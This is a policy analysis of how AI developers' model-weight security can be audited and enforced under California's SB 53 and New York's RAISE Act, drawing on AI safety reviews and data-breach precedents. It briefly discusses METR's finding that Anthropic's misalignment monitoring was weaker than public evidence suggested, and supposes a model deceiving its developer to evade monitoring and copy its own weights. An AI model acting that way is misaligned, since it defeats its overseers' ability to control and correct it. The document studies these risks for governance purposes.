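In a security audit, an engineer might tell an assessor that a whole team shares one password to the system that stores the weights. Under the rule on employees, if the assessor has no access to that system and OpenAI will not confirm the claim, the public would learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The engineer also might not speak up at all. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it without the company's prior approval. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also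 complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's conditions. Its staff get six weeks of access, which the group says is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI decides on requests for more, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar restriction on an audit of weight security would be serious, because unreleased models are the ones whose weights SB 53 tells developers to protect.

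Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for the full audit report. To get the full version of a voluntary assessment, an attorney general would first have to learn that it contains something important, and then use general investigative powers.

### What METR found in the unpublished material

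An outside reviewer's access can change the conclusion, as a METR review from October 2026 illustrates. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, under an agreement that predated the employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

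Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". From examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one, they concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

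METR's finding was about misalignment risk and does not show that Anthropic protects its weights badly. In the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), model weight security appears in an appendix to the misalignment section, as one of several ways to block a model's harmful actions, and takes up less than a page. But the problem METR found could easily arise with weight security too, because developers have even better reasons to keep security details out of public documents. Anyone who judged security from the published version might rate the defences too highly, as readers of Anthropic's public report might have done with its monitoring.

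METR has also disagreed with Anthropic after getting much more access. Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. So reviewers who depend on a company's cooperation can still publish an unwelcome conclusion, at least when the disagreement is moderate.

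Giving auditors access creates a security risk, because an auditor who knows a developer's weak points becomes a target. Attackers might find it easier to steal an audit report that describes a developer's defences than to break into the developer. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. The May attempt failed, and METR believes that the attackers saw no sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

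### Auditors who depend on the company

Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron, is the best-known example of an auditor with reasons to please its client. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, and it emerged that accounts Andersen had approved hid much of the company's debt. One scandal cannot show how often fees influence auditors, though, and Andersen might have missed or excused the problems for other reasons.

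*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives better evidence. It reports a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

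The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the method of payment. The re-measurements would also be hard to copy in AI security. A second reading from a chimney can show that the first was false, but a second auditor who thinks a company's security is poor may simply disagree with the first about what is reasonable. Random checks would work best for the factual parts of an audit, such as whether the access logs match the approvals.

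The embedded assessors have partly avoided the payment problem. Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But an unpaid assessor still needs the company's permission to come back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while hoping for better access in the next assessment. OpenAI also had to approve the staff Transluce sent, and could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

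An attorney general would have little reason to treat Goodfire's work with OpenAI as an independent audit, though the work may well make OpenAI's models safer. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

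The harshest criticism of METR came before its team started at Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that the company cannot take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside, since an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally have a conflict of interest. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence of its independence, but they cannot show how it would behave if its conclusion threatened to stop a major release. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the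 arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank has no power to remove its examiners.

### Licensing, rotation and public appointment

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register and inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. The risk of losing the right to practice would give auditors a reason to be strict with clients, which SB 1047's small penalties would hardly have done. A licensing body would first have to decide what an AI security auditor must know to be competent, and experts still disagree about how to stop the strongest attackers.

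Rotation means replacing the auditor after a fixed time. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the lead partner on an audit to change every five years, though the client can keep the same firm, while EU law generally makes large listed companies change firms after ten years. A new auditor has less to lose by reporting an old problem. But rotation needs several qualified firms, and few groups have both the skills to assess a frontier developer and the security to protect its secrets. Each change would also give another organisation a detailed account of the developer's weak points. Brundage and colleagues propose two safeguards that would work even with few auditors: cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, and standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

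Public appointment most directly addresses the problem the Gujarat experiment studied. A state agency would choose the auditor and developers would pay into a common fund, so an auditor who reported bad security would not lose a client. The EU AI Act already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. An American state could do the same, but it would need people who could tell a good security auditor from a bad one.

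### Audit rules since SB 1047

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and whether any part of it was too unclear to determine compliance. But the auditor would have had no general duty to judge whether the company's security was good enough. The final law dropped the audit requirement, but it requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A developer that promises an outside security test and then skips it could therefore break the law.

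A separate California bill, AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, would have made AI auditors enrol with the Government Operations Agency before conducting audits that state law requires. It would also have given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. The state would have known who was conducting these audits and had a record of complaints, but enrolment would not have tested whether auditors could recognise poor security.

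Another approach would have the state approve private bodies to set standards and certify developers against them. Fathom, an American nonprofit, promotes this idea under the name "independent verification organizations". Under an early version, California's SB 813 as introduced in 2025, the Attorney General would have approved these bodies, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", and certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification, and also to choose the most lenient approved body. If a certifier's standard for weight security was too low, the legal protection could have made it harder for victims of a theft to show that the developer had been careless.

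At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four assessments as fulfilling that pledge, and thinks this is plausible. If the assessments do fulfill it, a company can keep the pledge without letting any outsider examine its weight security.

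Under California's privacy law, businesses whose handling of personal information poses a significant risk to consumers' security must complete cybersecurity audits. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules for these audits have been in force since January 2026, and the largest businesses must complete their first audit by April 2028. The auditor can be an employee who is kept independent of the security work under review, but cannot rely mainly on management's assurances. A frontier developer with millions of users would probably have to comply. The audit would cover the systems that protect personal information, so it would cover the security of model weights only where the weights share defences with that information, such as a common login system. The business must certify to the agency each year that it completed the audit, but does not have to submit the report.

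## What state attorneys general can enforce in California and New York

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General has no auditor's report to start from. The office has to find out for itself whether a developer broke the law and then persuade a court. It can seek the law's penalties for only four kinds of violation, which New York's RAISE Act copies.

### The violations in SB 53

A large frontier developer can owe a civil penalty if it:

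- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, or leaves out required content
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, about how it manages that risk, or about whether it follows its frontier AI framework
- fails to report a "critical safety incident", a category that covers only certain serious events
- fails to follow its own framework.

The California Legislature capped the penalty at $1 million per violation and tied the amount to the violation's severity, but it did not explain how to count violations. Suppose a company promises in its framework that two people will approve every copy of the model weights, but 40 copies are made with only one approval each. The Attorney General could argue for 40 violations and $40 million. The company would answer that it broke one promise and owes at most $1 million. For a company just above the law's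 $500 million revenue threshold, the larger penalty would be about 8 percent of a year's revenue and the smaller about 0.2 percent.

The rule on false statements depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A false claim about weight security is easiest to prosecute if the developer presented that security as protection against such an incident, or as something its framework requires. A developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

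Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including incident reporting and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. SB 53 lets employees ask a court for an injunction against retaliation, but it gives the Attorney General no similar power over a developer's security. To make a company fix its defences, the Attorney General would need another statute, most obviously California's unfair competition law. That law allows the Attorney General to seek court orders and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for unlawful business practices, which courts usually take to include breaches of other statutes. The legislature wrote that SB 53 does not limit remedies under existing law.

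### Checking the promise instead of the security

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary company commitments into public accountability that the state can enforce. A prosecutor therefore has to prove that a company broke a commitment. Under SB 1047, the prosecutor would have had to prove that the company's protections were unreasonable, probably with expert witnesses on both sides.

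A framework might promise that security staff will check every 90 days who can access the model weights. If the last check was seven months ago, the Attorney General would need only the framework and the company's records to prove the violation, not an expert on foreign hackers. But if staff check on time and approve access for 600 people each time, the company has kept its promise. The Attorney General would then have no case under the framework clause, even though that number would alarm most security engineers.

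After the state has proved a violation, the quality of the developer's security can still affect the penalty, which depends on severity. A court would probably want to know whether the missed checks left the weights exposed or were a lapse in paperwork. The Attorney General would then need technical evidence, but only to argue about the size of the penalty.

Developers can also change the promises in their frameworks. SB 53 requires them to review the framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It does not require the justification to be a good one. A company that struggles to keep a promise can therefore weaken it, though it remains liable for breaking the old version while that version applied. During the 30 days, a company might also be following the new version while the public can still see only the old one, and SB 53 does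 not specify which version binds the company in that period.

Some promises may not be public, since developers can redact details that would endanger their cybersecurity. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no special power to demand that text. Under California's general investigation law, the office can subpoena documents and question witnesses, but it needs some reason to start an investigation.

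### Whether a vague framework protects the company

A specific promise, such as requiring two approvals for every copy of the weights, is easier to enforce than a promise of appropriate access controls. Critics can therefore object that SB 53 encourages vague promises, because a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by deleting numbers, deadlines and named measures from its framework without improving its security.

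The statutes limit this a little. A framework must describe how the developer approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", and the Attorney General could argue that a framework that names no practices does not describe them and so itself violates the law. That argument is stronger in New York, where the law requires detail. But neither law sets a minimum, and in California a few general sentences about encryption and access might be enough.

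Publishing the frameworks also puts some pressure on companies. Customers, journalists and rivals can see that one developer commits to two approvals while another commits to nothing specific. A developer that makes its framework vaguer has to announce and explain the change. The pressure is weaker on a company whose framework was vague from the start, because it has no such change to explain.

Employees can tell the Attorney General what the vague words in a developer's framework mean in practice. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer could report as such a danger that 600 people can copy the model's weights, even if the framework doesn't limit how many people can. The Attorney General would know about the weakness but might still have no violation of SB 53 to sue over.

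Deception law also covers what a company says outside its framework. If a developer publishes a vague framework but tells customers that no foreign government could steal its models, the Attorney General can test that claim. Under New York's FAIR Business Act, the Attorney General can now sue over unfair and abusive conduct as well as deception, and no longer has to show that the conduct was aimed at consumers or affected the public at large, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026). This helps in cases against AI developers, which often sell to other businesses. The state might even be able to argue that weak security is itself unfair, whatever the company had promised, as regulators have done after data breaches.

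Vague claims also help companies here, because American courts often excuse general boasts such as "industry-leading security" as sales talk that no reasonable buyer would rely on. These rules make it risky for a company to publish an empty framework or claim defences that don't exist, but they do little about one that promises modest security, claims nothing more elsewhere and keeps its promise.

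### What California learns without asking

Developers must report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the report form, developers give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. This information is enough to alert a prosecutor but would reveal little about the company's defences.

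Large developers also send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) notes that developers often run more advanced models internally than any they have released, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A summary might mention a badly protected copy of the weights, but the law does not require it to.

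The Attorney General may never see these risk summaries. The legislature expressly allowed the emergency office to pass incident reports to other state agencies, but that clause does not cover the risk summaries. The legislature also told the office to restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

Employees can report directly to the Attorney General, including through an existing state hotline. The new protections cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Engineers who protect the model weights probably qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers other staff who report violations. A developer may not punish a covered employee for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and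 convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints, update the person who complained every month, and report to the company's officers and directors every quarter. Complaints made this way don't go to the state, but the process creates records that an investigator could later demand.

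Employees are probably the Attorney General's best source on the security of model weights. An engineer can explain, for example, that the approval system has been broken since spring and where to find the logs, details that a quarterly summary is unlikely to include. But the state depends on someone deciding to come forward.

Incident reports, risk summaries and employee reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will see very little of this material. From January 2027, the emergency office and the Attorney General must each publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the reports they have reviewed.

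### A theft that hurts nobody

SB 53 does not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody is hurt. Unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

The other kinds of incident rarely cover the theft of a model's files by a person. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, but the definition requires the model itself to do something dangerous. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore have to report that a model used deception to copy its own weights, but not that a spy took the same files.

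The 24-hour rule does not help either. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death, but a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after someone has been hurt. Read literally, SB 53 would let a developer stay silent even if it knew that a terrorist group had taken its weights and planned to use them, though a sensible company would call the FBI anyway.

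Requiring an injury before a theft must be reported is a poor way to separate serious thefts from trivial ones. A thief may wait months before using a model, and investigators may never trace the harm back to the stolen copy. By the time a report is due, the state has lost the chance to make the company fix its defences before anyone is hurt. There is still a case for a narrow definition, because "unauthorized access" could include an employee opening the wrong folder, and an agency that received hundreds of such reports might miss the important one.

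SB 53's employee protections use a broader definition, which includes thefts that damage property or cause its loss. That definition affects only which employees the law protects, not what the company must report. Still, an engineer who learned of an undisclosed theft could tell the Attorney General if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken its framework. The company may keep quiet about the theft, but the Attorney General could sue if it falsely denied in public that anyone had taken the weights.

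An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act defined safety incidents more broadly. According to the National Law Review, its list included theft, accidental release, unauthorised access and "escape of model weights". The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definition instead, including its requirement of death or injury.

### New York's registration, reports and rules

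When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first RAISE Act, she wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law largely leaves developers to supply the specifics in their frameworks, though the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in the Department of Financial Services can add rules.

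From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without registering with DIGIT and paying a share of the cost of administering the law. The registration, which the company must renew every two years, lists its names, offices, major owners and contact people, but nothing about its security. DIGIT can fine an unregistered company $1,000 a day after a hearing, without going to court. That is $365,000 a year, which would be a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a spokesperson declined to give specifics about enforcement against unregistered companies, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

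Developers must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. A company therefore cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. DIGIT must also consider sending incident reports and risk summaries to the Attorney General, which gives New York's Attorney General a clearer route to the summaries than California's has.

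The final RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, although an earlier version banned retaliation, according to the National Law Review. New York's general labour law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the Attorney General asked AI workers in September 2026 to report such practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished.

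DIGIT's rulemaking power could matter most for stolen weights. The office may consider extra reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and one example in the law is requiring developers to send it their frameworks. DIGIT could probably also require reports of thefts that hurt nobody. It is less certain that the state could penalize a developer for ignoring such a rule. The Attorney General can sue over a failure to report an incident "as required by" the act's reporting section, but a duty that DIGIT added would come from a different section. The state would have to argue that the missing report was a document the act required, because failing to provide one is another of the four violations.

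Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025) notes that New York's penalty limits of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones are a tenth of those in the version legislators passed in June 2025. A developer may argue that someone else was responsible for any harm. For example, a company whose weights were stolen from a rented data centre could blame the data centre's owner. That argument might reduce a penalty based on severity, but it would not obviously excuse the company for ignoring its own framework.

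| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to DIGIT |
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | No report required | No report required, unless DIGIT adds a rule |
| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule DIGIT accepts |
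| Employee reports | Specific protections in the law | General labour law; the Attorney General's portal |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

### The people available to judge

On 21 September 2026, New York Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, who became deputy director. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). His background is good preparation for writing rules and finding gaps in a framework, but DIGIT would need people with other skills to judge whether a company's defences would stop a foreign intelligence service.

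DIGIT has some places to find security specialists. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the Department of Financial Services has a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement, so Gilman should have experienced colleagues there. The new New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Capital funding usually pays for buildings and equipment, so it is unclear from the sum how many security specialists the center will employ. DIGIT can recover its costs from developers, so its growth does not depend entirely on the state budget.

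Attorney General Letitia James announced her own team on 17 November, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) will lead enforcement of the act and give technical help to other investigators, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, heads the unit. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that hiring was under way, but neither outlet gave a headcount or a budget.

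The unit will also handle consumer privacy, digital scams, chatbots' responses to suicidal users, chatbot features that could harm children, and AI-generated intimate images, according to StateScoop. Those cases have identifiable victims who complain. A developer with poorly guarded weights may have no victims yet, so the unit could easily postpone that investigation.

SB 53 created no comparable office in California and charges developers no fees to pay for one. The Attorney General must find technical experts within existing resources or hire outside ones for each case. The state has already sued OpenAI, so the lack of a dedicated office has not prevented enforcement. StateScoop reported that in September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system for independent audits of AI models' safety. Those audits could eventually give prosecutors outside findings to use.

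### Whether federal law will override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. SB 53 includes a clause under which it does not apply wherever federal law preempts it. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state AI laws in the past year were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

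President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the US attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It does not cancel any state law, so state attorneys general can keep enforcing theirs unless a court stops them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that existing federal rules already override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. Facing court challenges from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, Colorado had already replaced that act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled.

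In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft in June that would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those subjects cover most of SB 53 and RAISE, and the independent audits that an Illinois law will require from 2027. The word "new" may exempt California's law, which is already in force.

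As Trahan's November summary describes it, the bill would protect state laws much more. Under its "floor preemption", a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal law did. It would be easy to compare New York's 72-hour deadline with a longer federal one, but harder to decide whether a law that enforces companies' own promises protects people more than one that sets a low but fixed standard. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the leading bill is being rewritten to protect stronger state rules.

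Supporters of preemption argue that AI developers serve the whole country and should have one set of rules. A White House official told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hurt American innovation, and that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, complain that legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are imposing their will on everyone else. They are right that one state's security rules can affect the whole country, because a developer cannot protect the same weights one way for California and another for Texas.

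The complaint that state laws conflict is weaker for these two. New York copied most of California's text, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Both states can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, if the federal government adopts one. Each law holds a developer to the developer's own framework, so neither imposes a particular level of security on the rest of the country.

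Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, and his group says the same of the Federal Trade Commission. Opponents also worry that Congress would remove the state rules and put little in their place. Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions", and a safety group told Roll Call that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

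Even the FRONTIER Act would not preempt generally applicable state law. If Congress passed the Act and the courts read it broadly, an attorney general might lose the power to penalise a developer for ignoring its own framework, but could still sue under ordinary deception law if the developer lied to customers about its security.

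## How "reasonable security" was decided in data-breach cases

State attorneys general have for years enforced an undefined security duty in cases about personal data. California law, for example, requires businesses to protect residents' personal information with "reasonable security procedures and practices" but does not list any. Troutman's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) tracked 307 enforcement activities by state attorneys general in privacy, cybersecurity and AI through April 2026. To win a security case, an attorney general has to argue which measures the company should have had. A prosecutor applying a standard of reasonable care to model weights would have to do the same.

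### Two lists of safeguards

In February 2016 Kamala Harris, then California's Attorney General, published a report on data breaches from the previous four years. Jones Day's *California Attorney General Releases Data Breach Report* (2016) noted that the office had never explained what it considered reasonable. Harris adopted 20 controls published by the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, as the "minimum level of information security" for organisations that hold personal information. The controls include keeping an inventory of devices, restricting administrator accounts and reviewing logs. According to Hunton's *California Attorney General Releases Report Defining "Reasonable" Data Security* (2016), the report said that failing to implement every control that applied to an organisation's environment "constitutes a lack of reasonable security".

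Under that rule a prosecutor would need to find only one missing control. But Harris had issued a report, not a regulation, so no court had to follow it. Hogan Lovells' *Reasonable Security Becomes Reasonably Clear to the California Attorney General* called the report a "striking effort to regulate-by-report". An article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, argued that the office had turned an "aspirational ceiling" into a floor, because the 20 controls contained more than 100 smaller ones. The objection is fair for a small shop but weak for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

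New York put its list of safeguards in a statute, the SHIELD Act. Legislators introduced it at the request of the Attorney General's Department of Law, according to the New York State Senate's *Stop Hacks and Improve Electronic Data Security Act*. Since March 2020 the act has required businesses that hold New Yorkers' private information to maintain "reasonable safeguards", as IRMI's *The New York SHIELD Act Reasonable Security Requirement* explains. A business complies automatically if it already follows certain other rules, such as the federal ones on health data. It also complies if it runs a security programme with the safeguards the act lists, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York Amends Data Breach Notification Statute*.

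The SHIELD Act's list mostly describes how to manage security. A business should put someone in charge, identify foreseeable risks, train its staff and test its main controls. Several items depend on what is reasonable, so a company that completes every step can still disagree with the Attorney General about whether it did enough.

### The Illuminate Education settlement

Illuminate Education sells software that American schools use to track students' progress. In November 2025 it settled with the attorneys general of California, New York and Connecticut over a breach nearly four years earlier.

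According to the New York Attorney General's settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, attackers tried five stolen access keys on Illuminate's Amazon cloud accounts in late December 2021. They got in with the fifth, which belonged to an employee who had left years before. By 8 January they had copied hundreds of unencrypted database backups containing students' names, birth dates, disability information and disciplinary records. Illuminate noticed only when the attackers began deleting files. The stolen data covered about 1.7 million current and former students in New York alone.

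The investigators had good records to work from. Illuminate had hired a cybersecurity firm to trace the intrusion, and an Amazon monitoring tool had flagged 44 unusual events in the first week, which nobody at the company had looked at. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the tool also could not send alerts, and Illuminate never analysed its own activity logs. In 2020 and 2021, an outside security firm had warned the company of a "High risk" from inactive accounts and passwords that never expired. The warnings concerned an internal server and the attackers entered through the cloud, but the warnings still made it hard for Illuminate to claim that it didn't know about the problem.

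Even with these records, Illuminate never learned how the attackers got the keys. It also undercounted the affected New York students by about 600,000 until it redid the analysis under new owners in 2023. An outside assessment in April 2022, three months after the breach, gave the company an A- but listed several high-risk vulnerabilities, so an attorney general should be wary of a good overall grade.

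New York found unreasonable security in six areas, and California alleged it in three. Both named poor control of accounts and poor monitoring. Only New York cited the lack of encryption, and only California cited keeping the backups in the same part of the network as the live data, which let the attackers reach both. Some of the difference comes from the laws involved. New York relied on its deception statute and an education law whose rules require encryption of student data, and did not use the SHIELD Act. California called separate backups "basic security and common sense" in its complaint, which never mentions the 20 controls from 2016.

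The two states ordered many of the same improvements, but California's terms, in the California Attorney General's *[Proposed] Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, set tighter deadlines for closing accounts:

| Failure | New York's terms | California's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Former employee's access still worked | Remove access promptly; audit every year | End access within 24 hours; check accounts every quarter |
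| Nobody noticed the intruders | Software that detects unusual behaviour and alerts staff | Review of activity logs in real time |
| Unencrypted student data | Encrypt it | Encrypt it where reasonable and appropriate |
| Backups kept with live data | No specific term | Keep backups in a separate network segment |
| Known weaknesses left open | Fix serious ones within 30 days | Scan for weaknesses; test by attacking every year |

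New York also required Illuminate to have an outside audit within a year, send the report to the state, and have further audits in each of the next three years. The three states received $5.1 million, including $3.25 million for California, according to Insurance Journal (2025). New York received $1.7 million, about a dollar for each affected student there. Illuminate did not admit liability, and no judge heard evidence on whether its security had been reasonable.

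Part of New York's case concerned promises Illuminate had made in its contracts with school districts to encrypt data and to close the accounts of departing employees automatically. Checking whether Illuminate had kept those promises was simpler than judging whether its security was reasonable. The state would do much the same when comparing a frontier developer's conduct with its published framework.

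### Fair notice in *FTC v. Wyndham*

The US Constitution bars the government from punishing someone under a law that gives no fair notice of what it prohibits. In the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), a hotel company argued that the duty to have reasonable cybersecurity gave no such notice.

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. They took the payment card details of more than 619,000 consumers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, sued under a 1914 statute that bans "unfair" business practices and does not mention cybersecurity. It alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card details in readable text, and that the user name and password for at least one hotel's system were both "micros", after the software's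 maker. Wyndham asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the FTC had never told companies which security practices the law required.

The appeals court let the case continue. It held that poor cybersecurity can be an unfair practice, and that Wyndham was entitled to fair notice of what the statute meant but not to know with "ascertainable certainty" which practices the FTC thought the statute required. The court left open whether a company might be entitled to more precise notice when judges defer to an agency's interpretation.

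The statutory test is whether a practice is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The court treated this as a cost-benefit test that compares the probability and size of the harm with the cost of stronger security. A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find that its conduct fails that test. The law need not have "such precision as would eliminate all close calls".

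The judges did not decide whether Wyndham's security failed the test, and the company settled a few months later. The ruling interprets a federal statute, so state courts do not have to follow it. But state laws must also give fair notice, so an attorney general could use the same reasoning to defend a state duty of reasonable security.

The Wyndham ruling would help most against a company with very bad security. The judges stressed that the FTC had accused Wyndham of having no firewall at all at critical points, rather than a weak one, and that the company should have known better after the second attack. A frontier developer that had good basic protections and lost its model weights only because a spy bribed an engineer would have a better argument that it couldn't have foreseen a court calling those protections unreasonable.

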